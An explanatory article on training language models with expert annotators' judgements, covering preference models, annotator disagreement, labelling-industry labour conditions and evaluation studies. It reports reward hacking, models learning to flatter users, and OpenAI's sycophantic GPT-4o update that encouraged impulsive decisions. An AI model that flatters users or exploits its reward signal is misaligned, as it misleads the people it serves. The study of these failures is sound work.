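# Collecting and using expert judgements to train AI when the experts disagree

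## Labels, preferences and reward models

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. They then train it further on human judgements of its answers, so that it produces more of the kind of answers people rate highly. Developers pay people, called annotators, to label or judge this data. For questions of law, medicine or finance, they increasingly hire expert annotators, chosen for their professional training or experience in the field.

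Experts disagree with each other, and the same expert may judge the same answer differently a month later. A developer who trains a model on their judgements has to interpret that disagreement. The usual training method assumes the simplest interpretation, that each judgement is a noisy measurement of quality on a single scale shared by all the experts.

### Questions with and without an answer key

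An annotator can enter "this image contains a bicycle", "this sum is correct" or "this legal advice is better than that" in a single spreadsheet cell. These labels differ in what a project manager can do when two annotators disagree.

If annotators disagree about whether an image shows a bicycle, someone can look again. For unclear cases, such as a tricycle or a lone wheel behind a fence, the project needs a rule about what counts, which settles most disagreements. Developers can also score answers about images by measurement. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that handles both images and text. Its reward for locating an object is calculated from the overlap between the region the model marks and the true region, or from the distance between them. Checking a sum needs no annotator, because a program can compare the final number with a stored answer and produce the same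 result every time.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) defines a task as verifiable when one can measure correctness objectively against a known right answer, as with mathematical solutions and computer code. It defines non-verifiable tasks as those with subjective criteria, such as aesthetics or creativity. Legal advice fits this second definition poorly, because few lawyers would accept that advice to a client is good or bad in the way a poem is. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), instead defines non-verifiable tasks as those that lack a ground-truth answer against which anyone could check correctness mechanically. This definition suits legal advice better, because advice can be better or worse even when no such answer exists.

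Suppose a tenant asks what to do about a landlord who will not repair the boiler. Answer A recommends paying the rent, sending a dated letter and complaining to the local authority. Answer B recommends withholding the rent, and explains the risk of eviction and how to set the money aside. A clerk could check parts of both answers, such as whether the statute they cite exists, but could not look up which answer is better. That depends on how much risk of eviction is worth a quicker repair, how this landlord is likely to react, and how much detail a worried layperson can use. Two lawyers who agree on every point of law can therefore prefer different answers. The outcome would not settle the question either, because the tenant follows only one piece of advice and bad advice sometimes turns out well.

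Developers have good reason to avoid such questions where they can. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this stage of training, advises making the task verifiable "if you possibly can", because a program that checks answers costs almost nothing to run and is harder to game than a learned scorer. The book adds that what the program checks must equal the goal. A check on whether the statute exists would train a model to cite real statutes, but the model could still give terrible advice. The book concedes that programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness in this way.

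Annotators may favour longer answers, or whichever answer they read first. According to the survey on reward modelling, these habits are harder to detect when there is no ground truth to calibrate against. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Checking the answer exposes an annotator who misjudges a sum, but an annotator who prefers fluent legal advice to sound legal advice may go unnoticed.

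### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method for training on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program produces an output, receives a numerical score (the reward signal), and becomes more likely to produce outputs that scored highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual sequence of steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. OpenAI made this sequence prominent with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

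The sequence starts with a model already trained on general text and human-written example answers. More examples would help, but good ones are slow and expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or safety are hard to capture in a single "correct" response. Comparing answers is easier. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that judging takes less skill than writing, so someone who could not write a good answer can often still pick the better of two.

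Language models generate text partly by chance, so the developer can sample several different answers to the same prompt. In a pairwise comparison, an annotator reads two of these answers and marks the better one. Some interfaces allow ties, but Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with no option for a tie. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. This discards the strength of the preference, so a lawyer who found A slightly clearer and a lawyer who thought B amounted to malpractice leave the same record.

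The preference record also omits the reason for the choice. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model's answer was Jacob Zuma. Another's was Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that this was true as of its last update and a suggestion to check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, but the data don't show whether this was for the correct name, the caution or the length. The dataset records this factual question in the same format as a question with no correct answer.

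Developers then train a reward model on human judgements to give any answer a numerical score. They usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number. They feed in prompts with answers and adjust the model until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The reward model is useful because annotators can judge only a limited number of pairs, while it can score answers that no person has read. This is also dangerous, because nobody has checked those scores.

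In the last step the language model generates answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers like the high-scoring ones. Developers add a brake. They maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

where the reference model is usually the language model as it stood before this step, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number β sets how hard the brake pulls. Without it, the language model may drift towards text that exploits weaknesses in the reward model, a failure known as reward hacking.

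Some developers have since replaced parts of this process. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes replacing the conventional reward model for hard-to-verify tasks with the language model itself, which grades answers under rubrics (lists of weighted criteria). Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, also train on rubric scores. DeepSeek still uses human annotations, though fewer of them, so it is still necessary to ask whose judgement a score represents.

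### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn comparisons into scores, a developer needs a rule that links the two. Nearly all reward models use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. As the gap in A's favour widens, the probability rises towards 100% without reaching it. A gap of 2.20 gives 90%, and a gap of 4.60 gives 99%.

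Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

and the developer averages it over all the comparisons. If the reward model gave the annotator's choice a probability near 1, the loss is close to zero. If it gave that choice a probability near 0, the loss is large. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, on differences in reward.

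Take 100 lawyers who compare the two answers to the tenant, and let 75 of them prefer A. Write d for the gap rA − rB and p for the probability that the formula assigns to A at that gap. The average loss is then

−0.75 ln p − 0.25 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where p equals 0.75. The odds p/(1 − p) are then 3 to 1, and since the gap in this model is the logarithm of the odds, d = ln 3, or about 1.10. The loss is 0.56 at this gap and 0.69 with no gap. At a gap of 3, the model is overconfident. It gives A a 95% chance although a quarter of the lawyers disagree, so the loss rises to 0.80, which is higher than with no gap.

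If all 100 had chosen A, every increase in the gap would lower the loss a little more. The gap would stop growing only because training stopped or because the model also had to fit other comparisons. Something similar happens when a project buys one judgement per pair, since each pair then looks unanimous. The reward model can learn a figure like 75% only from similar pairs on which other annotators chose the other way.

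The lawyers' votes determine only the difference between the two answers' scores. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the votes exactly as well as scores of 101.10 and 100, so a score of 2.3 has meaning only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt. A reward model's scores can therefore rank pieces of advice, but they can't show whether any of it is good enough to give to a client.

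The formula also predicts preferences between pairs of answers that nobody compared. If 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to a third answer, C, the gaps add up to 2.20 and the model predicts that 90% will prefer A to C. Real judges may not match this prediction. Lambert notes that preferences over complex things can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no three numbers can represent such preferences.

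Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the language model without a separate reward model. It starts from a mathematical fact about the objective with the brake. The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales, so that

rA − rB = β × [ln(new probability of A / old probability of A) − ln(new probability of B / old probability of B)]

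A developer can replace the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula with the right-hand side and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Liu and colleagues point out that DPO is simpler to run but makes the same assumptions, including that each answer has a single underlying score.

The same equation gives a rough idea of how often the trained language model would produce B, the answer 25 of the lawyers preferred. If the reference model was equally likely to produce either answer, then with β at 1 the ideal solution produces A three times as often as B, which matches the vote. With β at 0.1, it produces A 59,049 (3¹⁰) times as often. So although the reward model's scores reflect the lawyers' disagreement, a language model that optimises hard against those scores would almost never give the minority's advice.

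### One score for all judges

The score in the Bradley–Terry formula depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on the judge. This assumes, as Liu and colleagues state, that all annotators share one preference mechanism, although in practice they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether each annotator has a preference at all, and whether the task captures it. They accept that the standard model is a reasonable approximation when annotators understand the question in the same way, hold stable views, and work with an interface that does not distort those views. Many easy comparisons probably meet these conditions, but comparisons of professional advice on which competent people disagree are less likely to.

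The trouble is that very different panels of lawyers can produce the same 75%.

Suppose half the panel practises housing law and sees at once that answer B would get this tenant evicted, so all 50 choose A. The other half practises company law, cannot tell the answers apart, and splits evenly, which adds 25 votes to each side. The panel disagrees because its members differ in expertise. The votes for B contain no information about the tenant's problem, so the fitted gap of 1.10 understates how much better A is. Adding more housing lawyers to the panel would correct this error.

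Now suppose the panel consists of 100 housing lawyers, all of them competent. Seventy-five are cautious by professional habit and would always choose A. The other 25 believe that landlords respond only to pressure and would always choose B. Here the variation comes from taste or professional outlook, and the gap of 1.10 reflects whom the project recruited rather than the preference of any one lawyer. Had it hired 25 cautious lawyers and 75 combative ones, the gap would be −1.10 and the model would learn to favour B. More data from the same pool would make the estimate more precise, but it would still depend on who was recruited. Liu and colleagues regard the choice of what to estimate as the central statistical difficulty. The developer has to decide whether to estimate an average preference, a subgroup's, each individual's, or some compromise that holds up across all of them.

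An apparent disagreement of outlook can also be a misunderstanding about the question. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each annotator could apply their own definition consistently, so asking them again would not expose the problem, but clearer instructions might remove it.

In another panel, every lawyer leans towards A but would choose B one time in four, depending on the time of day, the previous case, or which risk came to mind first. The Bradley–Terry model suits this inconsistency within each person best, because the 75% is true of each lawyer as well as of the group. Ghafouri and colleagues allow that training on such a weak preference can be defensible. They are more critical when the choice changes with the wording or the order of the answers, since a reward model should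 learn neither effect, or when annotators had no view and chose an answer only because they had to give one.

Any real panel will mix these cases. In each of them, the reward model receives 75 records with A chosen and 25 with B chosen, and it fits a score difference of 1.10 between A and B. Some newer reward models drop the single score, and a few fit a separate score for each person, but they cannot recover information that nobody recorded. To tell the panels apart, a project has to record who made each judgement, what that person knows about the field, and what they chose when shown the pair again.

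## How labelling moved from objects to professional answers

The first large labelling projects did not need detailed records of each judge, because almost anyone could do the work or check it. That changed in stages over about fifteen years, as developers asked annotators about things that were increasingly hard to check.

### Objects in photographs and on roads

In 2009 a group at Princeton University led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li presented ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the object they show. The group gathered candidate pictures from search engines and hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Each worker saw a noun, its definition and a set of pictures, and marked the pictures that contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture. They disagreed more about hard categories such as "Burmese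 cat" than about easy ones such as "cat", so the group had to pay for more votes on the hard ones. But it could reasonably assume that the votes would settle on a right answer.

ImageNet grew to more than 14 million images, and in 2012 a neural network trained on part of it won an annual image-recognition contest by a wide margin. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, The Verge, 15 December 2025) credits Mechanical Turk with making the enormous datasets of that period possible. Workers on the platform earned pennies for labelling dogs and cats.

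Driverless cars created the next wave of demand for labelling in the mid-2010s. Their software has to locate pedestrians as well as detect them, so annotators drew boxes around people, stop signs and traffic cones in road footage. Scale AI, founded in San Francisco in 2016, sent this work to people around the world through its own platform, Remotasks, where software did part of the drawing. Drawing boxes took more care than naming the object in an image, but a reviewer could still see whether a box fitted.

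Dzieza and Field cite a 2021 study by Google researchers which found that AI developers saw data work as a regrettable chore to get done quickly and cheaply. That attitude was workable as long as a second worker, also low-paid, could catch the first one's mistakes by looking.

### Why general annotators were no longer enough

Labellers for chatbots work with written answers instead of drawing boxes around objects. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI used about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI gave them a screening test but did not select them on the basis of professional training. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, other developers wanted the same sort of data, and Scale supplied much of it.

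The other main supplier was Surge AI. Its founder, Edwin Chen, had worked at Google, Twitter and Facebook. He told Dzieza and Field that the data there had dismayed him because it was full of errors and made by people who earned minimal pay and lacked the relevant background. Surge recruited more selectively for its platform, Data Annotation Tech, and paid around $30 an hour.

General annotators can judge whether an answer is polite, clear and relevant. As models improved, more of the remaining errors were ones these annotators could not detect. If a fluent answer to the tenant with the broken boiler misstates how much notice a landlord must give, a layperson has no reason to doubt it. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP news agency report, describes the same need for specialists in mathematics, chemistry and less common languages.

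The first big orders were for programmers. In early 2024 Scale asked Mercor, a year-old recruitment company, for 1,200 software engineers. When some of the engineers complained of missed pay, Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody decided to sell directly to AI developers instead of going through Scale.

But hiring experts to compare answers did not solve the problem. According to Dzieza and Field, models trained on ratings tended to learn simple tricks, such as telling users they had made an excellent point. With expert raters, the answers often just sounded more expert. Models that passed bar exams still invented case law. Meanwhile, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had become much better at mathematics and programming through trial and error, because a program could check their answers. Developers wanted a comparable signal for a legal brief or a consulting analysis, so they paid professionals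 to write down what a good one contains.

People who write these rubrics told Dzieza and Field that it is not unusual to spend ten hours or more on one. In a medical test that OpenAI published, the rubric for a question about an unresponsive neighbour has 19 criteria, including whether the answer advises checking for a pulse and finding a defibrillator. People in the industry said that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. Scale also used professionals to build PRBench, a public set of law and finance questions with rubrics.

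The newest kind of work is building realistic tasks. Banks and law firms seldom hand over their files, so AI labs use experienced professionals to get around this, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (The Verge with New York Magazine, March 2026) describes projects that Mercor calls world-building. A team of consultants or bankers gets email accounts, calendars and a chat app, and plays the staff of an invented firm, in one case a mining company deciding whether to enter the data-centre business. The team writes a hundred or more documents. A second team uses these documents to set tasks that the model fails, then writes rubrics and ideal answers.

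Low-paid labelling has continued alongside this. Chen told Dzieza and Field that developers still buy the old types of data and that the total keeps growing. In October 2025 AFP interviewed Oskarina Fuentes, who works for five labelling platforms from Medellín, Colombia, and earns 5 to 25 US cents a task. It also interviewed Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has labelled images since 2018 and has had to outline wounds in crime-scene photographs. AFP put pay on Remotasks at around one cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale told the agency that its rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. The same company may sell both expert work and basic labelling. Mercor, which advertises its former Goldman Sachs analysts, also had about 5,000 people tagging the contents of Instagram videos in late 2025.

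### The trade in 2026

Most of the reporting on labelling companies covers four American firms. Scale was the best known until June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of it and hired its chief executive. Meta's rivals then took business elsewhere because they doubted Scale would stay neutral, although some major customers later came back. Surge had already overtaken Scale, with reported revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024 against Scale's $870 million.

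Handshake gained most visibly from Scale's trouble. It began in 2014 as a job site for students and entered the data business only in 2025. By that November, the new business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $150 million a year. The rate passed $1 billion in April 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026).

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a financial document reported by The Information in July and summarised by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026). About 91% of the money came from companies that develop AI models, and Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that investors had put in another $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion. Relying on so few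 customers is risky. Appen, an Australian labelling company that once earned 80% of its revenue from five clients, lost 97% of its market value between August 2020 and December 2025.

The annotators are a mixed group. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off corporate professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who annotate in the evening, and new graduates with advanced degrees. Nieman Lab interviewed Carla McCanna, a recent journalism graduate with no experience of data work. A recruiter from Outlier, a Scale subsidiary, had found McCanna through the university's Handshake portal.

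Applicants to Mercor usually deal with software first. Dzieza describes how a former journalist, called Katya in the article, had a video interview with an AI interviewer named Melvin, which asked specific questions about Katya's résumé. Some weeks later Mercor sent an offer, with a contract to sign, a background check and monitoring software to install. Labelbox, a smaller competitor, also uses an AI interviewer. These steps can establish that someone has practised law and can talk about it, but an interview is poor evidence of whether that person gives sound and consistent judgements of other people's legal advice.

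Advertised pay for professionals is high. In October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). A month later, *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) put the rate for specialised professionals at $100 an hour or more. A year earlier, AFP had found Outlier offering experts in subjects such as biology $30 to $50 an hour.

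Average earnings look more modest. According to a July 2026 *New York Times* report cited by *Human Resources Director*, Mercor was paying more than 30,000 contractors over $4 million a day. That is about $133 each per day, or 80 minutes' work at $100 an hour. Many must therefore work short days or earn much less than the headline rates.

The work varies by project. On Katya's first project, hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed checklists, then passed them to other workers for review. Each task took several hours. On the next project, Katya scored what seemed to be real conversations between users and a chatbot for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. The offer for that project came at 6.30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later. On such projects, a manager announces in a group chat that tasks are coming, and workers rush to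 claim them before they run out. Workers know the customer only as "the client" and may not discuss the details of the work outside the project.

### Contracts, lawsuits and replacement

Much of the insecurity comes from how developers buy data. In a typical order, as Dzieza describes it, a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and asks a data firm for chemists. The chemists work until they have produced a batch of data, and then the project stops while the developer trains on it and checks the effect. The developer may come back with changed instructions that make each task slower. The data firm has already quoted a price, so it cuts pay or tells people to speed up. Or the developer may now want only organic chemists, and everyone else loses the work.

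The data firms pass this uncertainty on to annotators by treating them as independent contractors, who in the United States have no right to overtime pay, paid leave or unemployment benefits. Katya's first project stopped after two days, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later. In November 2025 Mercor ended the Instagram project, which paid $21 an hour, and invited the same people to do the same job under a new name for $16. That was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in those states, but that people already on the project could continue at that rate.

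By March 2026, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor in six months, following similar suits against Surge and Scale, and Scale was settling. The plaintiffs argue that the firms exert "extraordinary control" over annotators and should therefore treat them as employees. Other suits accuse Scale of leaving wages unpaid and of exposing people to traumatic material without proper safeguards. Scale declined to discuss the cases with AFP, but said that it warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time and offers mental-health support. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that the jobs are "project based contract work" which can pause or end at any time, and that many of the complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job.

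Many professionals also believe that they are training their own replacements. A screenwriter told Dzieza that an Emmy-winning documentary-maker had said, "I'm being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave." There is some evidence that particular kinds of work run out. One annotator with a master's degree in linguistics had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, each built on a question the model got wrong. By late 2025 the model was answering nearly every question correctly, one rubric a week was a good result, and the project closed.

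Foody answers that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable, because every job will need its own AI agents. Spending supports this so far. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Dzieza and Field that developers were spending more than ever on human data, although the need for it would fall as models improved if the developers' hopes were right. Both accounts can be true, since the industry can grow while linguists lose work because the new demand is for nurses.

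### How pay and time limits could affect the judgements

Journalists have documented the working conditions far better than anyone has documented their effect on the data. But one retail expert told Dzieza about using chatbots to do a task after Mercor cut its target time from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. The expert switched off the monitoring software, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for a prompt that would defeat them, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. The customer, who was paying for an expert's knowledge, therefore received work partly written by a chatbot. Data firms forbid this and say they use monitoring software partly to prevent it.

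The other effects are inferred. In a 2025 Guardian interview, relayed by Human Resources Director, a person who rated Google's AI products said their time limit had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes the rater had to read about 500 words, check the facts and give a score. Reading takes two or three minutes, which leaves little time to look up a doubtful medical claim. A lawyer with the same limit could confirm that a cited case exists, but perhaps not that later courts still follow it. Annotators who run out of time will probably judge by what they can see quickly, such as length, layout and a confident tone. If they all do so, they may agree closely with each other, and the reward model will learn a preference that none of them would defend after an hour's thought.

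Hourly pay protects against rushing only if people can safely take the time they need. Several workers at Mercor said that colleagues who exceeded the target time lost their place on the project. One, called Chris in the article, stopped the timer while reading instructions and finished slow tasks unpaid. The time logs would therefore understate how long Chris worked, and a manager checking them for hasty work could mistake careful judgements for quick ones. Fear of removal could also lead annotators to give whatever answer they expect a reviewer to accept, which would hide real differences of professional opinion.

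Pay and scheduling also affect who is on the panel. A rate of $50 an hour, for tasks that appear without warning in the evening, will attract few established partners in law firms. It may attract many recent graduates and people between jobs, who may be excellent judges but whose outlook may not be typical of the profession. Stop-start contracts also make it hard to tell how stable that outlook is. Showing a lawyer the same two answers a month later requires a budget for keeping that lawyer on.

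## Choosing who judges and what they are asked

Before hiring anyone, a project has to split the question "which answer is better?" into parts, because different people are qualified to judge different parts. Housing lawyers can say whether a tenant may lawfully withhold rent. Tenants can say whether a worried layperson would understand the advice, which lawyers may judge badly because they already know what the terms mean. Some questions need both groups, such as whether a risk of eviction is worth taking. A lawyer can estimate the risk, but the tenant bears it and may not share the lawyer's caution.

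### What experts and users notice

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared what experts and lay users look for in an answer. They interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services, and asked each to write criteria for a good answer. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily values of fibre and protein. A lay user wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. Lay users generally asked for plain language, a clear layout and food they could afford. A judge using the dietitian's criteria would reject a bad recommendation that the lay user's criteria would allow, but lay criteria are also useful because some people can't follow a technically perfect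 answer.

Users are less reliable as judges of correctness. In a small medical test in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The laypeople rated all three models favourably, with little difference between them. For ChatGPT, laypeople tended to find answers harder to understand when physicians scored them as more complete and accurate. Training on lay ratings of clarity alone could therefore make a model's answers less complete.

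Something similar may happen in law. Participants in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) who did not know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on it when it came from a language model than when it came from a lawyer. This doesn't show that the model's advice was worse. The experimenters did not match the two sources for length or complexity, and lawyers often hedge, which may put readers off even when the doubt is justified. But a client's thumbs-up would reflect the same willingness to act, whether or not the advice was legally sound.

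Users also give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated answers from a sycophantic model, which affirmed their existing beliefs, about 9% higher in quality than answers from a model that did not.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and users in a small trial seemed to like the result. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Nobody had asked the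 testers specifically about sycophancy, and their vague unease was easy to overrule when the user data looked good.

### Emotional support

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) examined whether laypeople would notice this kind of agreement if asked to look for it. They took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented about a problem or asked for advice, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answer each one three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist.

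The team scored the answers for nine behaviours in three groups, called Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Suppose someone writes that their sister missed their birthday because she has never cared about them. Saying that this must hurt is soothing, suggesting that the sister may have had another reason is reframing, and agreeing that she has never cared is endorsing.

Two other language models scored nearly 9,000 answers. The friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the plain version. The friend version also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist version did the opposite. The differences from the plain version in endorsing and reframing were modest, between 0.08 and 0.22 of a standard deviation.

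The team then had two human raters from a university's professional counselling programme independently score 60 of the answers. Separately, 94 American adults recruited online each read one post and its three answers in random order, without knowing that a model had written the answers. They looked for the same nine behaviours, described in simpler words, and rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. About three people rated each answer.

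When both trained raters had marked a soothing behaviour as present, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. The figure was 67% for reframing and 60% for endorsement. There were only 30 endorsement cases, of which the lay majority marked 18, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The lay raters rarely saw endorsement where there was none. Their average helpfulness ratings were almost the same for all three versions, at 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the plain answer.

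The trained raters also had trouble judging endorsement. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.40 for endorsement and 0.80 for soothing, where 1 is perfect. The 30 cases were the clearer ones, on which both trained raters agreed, and the lay raters still missed 12 of them. But two people are a weak basis for an expert standard. Endorsement can also be right, since some people have been treated badly and deserve to be told so. The lay raters were judging replies to strangers, so they may have read them differently than someone in distress would.

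The study therefore shows that helpfulness ratings are a poor measure of how often a model endorses what people tell it. It doesn't show that users are wrong to find a friendly answer helpful. To measure endorsement, a developer has to ask raters about it directly, and preferably raters who are trained. The lay raters missed many cases even with a detailed questionnaire, although some training might have helped them.

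For mixed questions, a project can have the groups judge in turn. Housing lawyers first reject any answer that misstates the law or hides a serious risk, and tenants then choose among the answers that remain. This prevents friendly but wrong advice from winning, and the project doesn't have to pay lawyers to judge the wording. The lawyers may still disagree about which risks are serious enough to reject an answer.

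### Comparisons, ratings and rubrics

The project also has to choose what its annotators enter on the screen. There are three common forms.

| Form | What the annotator records | Cost | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which of two answers is better | Quick to make, but the number of pairs grows fast | Whether either answer is good enough, how large the difference is, and the reason |
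| Rating scale | A number for each answer, such as 1 to 7 | One judgement per answer | Small differences between answers with the same number, and the reason |
| Rubric | Whether the answer meets each criterion | Slow to write and to apply | Any quality that the rubric's author left out |

Ratings put every answer on a common scale, so they could be the most informative of the three for the effort, but annotators may not use the scale finely or consistently. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) gives an extreme example from automated judges of speech. When the researchers added silence to recordings, one judge gave the padded and original versions identical scores about 85% of the time. In direct comparisons, the same judge preferred the padded version only 7% of the time. Its whole-number ratings hid this strong preference. Human raters with a short scale could easily have the same problem.

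The form can also change what annotators pay attention to. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators rated answers from 1 to 7, sometimes one at a time and sometimes in pairs. The two sets of ratings were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons, although the scale was the same. The paper attributes this to annotators focusing on different qualities when they see two answers together. For example, a lawyer might check a single memo for correctness and notice its tone only when a second memo is beside it.

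Comparing answers avoids the problem of what a score of 5 means, but it requires many judgements when a prompt has many answers. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparing every pair among k answers takes k(k − 1)/2 judgements, while scoring each answer takes k. Four answers need six comparisons or four scores.

### JudgmentBench

Few projects have tried two forms on the same tasks with the same pool of experts. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) did this for legal work with 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American law firms and took part without extra pay. The other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company that typically paid them $100 to $150 an hour.

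The 30 tasks came from a collection built by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. In one task, the model had to write to a client about what the client may do between signing and closing a deal. In another, it had to draft questions for prospective jurors. Each task came with a rubric that legal experts had written and other legal experts had reviewed.

Legal work has no answer key, so the team used answers whose order of quality was set in advance. It instructed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions at each level for each task.

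For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level, without the labels. The lawyer either scored all three answers against the rubric or compared all three pairs, with no option for a tie. The method alternated between tasks, so no lawyer used both on the same task. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

Lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of the comparisons. Rubric scores put two answers in the intended order 54.2% of the time, counting a tie as half right, which is little better than chance. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes and the median rubric score took 4.73 minutes. When Yang and colleagues pooled the judgements on each task, the average rank correlation between the resulting order and the intended one was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics.

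The difference looks enormous in the rank correlations, but 66.9% against 54.2% looks like a useful but ordinary improvement, even though both pairs of figures come from the same judgements. Pooling explains part of this. On each task, lawyers compared each pair of levels an average of 17 times. If 17 lawyers vote and each is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. The actual pooled results were not far from these figures. Comparisons put 91% of the pairs of levels in the right order, and averaged rubric scores put 57%.

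Having only three levels to rank in each task explains the rest. A rank correlation of 1 means the intended order, −1 means the reverse, and random orders average 0. With three items and no ties, the only possible values are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, and swapping two neighbours in the intended order lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. The pooled comparisons produced the intended order on at least 22 of the 30 tasks, so their average was close to 1. The rubrics' orders were not much better than random, so their average was close to 0.

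The figure of 0.908 therefore applies to a project that pools about 17 lawyers per pair. A project that buys one judgement per pair should expect something closer to 66.9%. Pooling helps only with errors that differ from lawyer to lawyer. If a rubric leaves out an important quality, every lawyer who uses it will miss that quality, and more scores will not help.

A rule in Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a sense of what the difference in accuracy costs. To have a 90% chance of telling a real preference from a coin toss, at the usual 5% significance level, a project needs about

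n = 2.63 / δ²

judgements, where δ is the distance from 50%. At 66.9%, δ is 0.169 and the project needs about 92 comparisons. At 54.2%, it would need nearly 1,500.

These times do not include the long work of writing the rubrics. But the time saved by comparing pairs instead of scoring answers shrinks as the number of answers grows. At the median times, comparing every pair among six answers would take 28.8 minutes, and scoring all six against a rubric would take 28.4. With more than six answers, comparison would be faster only if the project left out some pairs.

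### How far to trust the result

The intended order is right only if Claude followed its instructions. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences were realistic. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the excellent answer over the good one in 69 of 100 cases, and the good one over the intermediate one in 67 of 100. The team chose a method that produced fairly subtle differences because obvious ones would have made the comparisons too easy. Some "good" answers may have been better than the "excellent" ones beside them, and a lawyer who noticed this would be counted as wrong.

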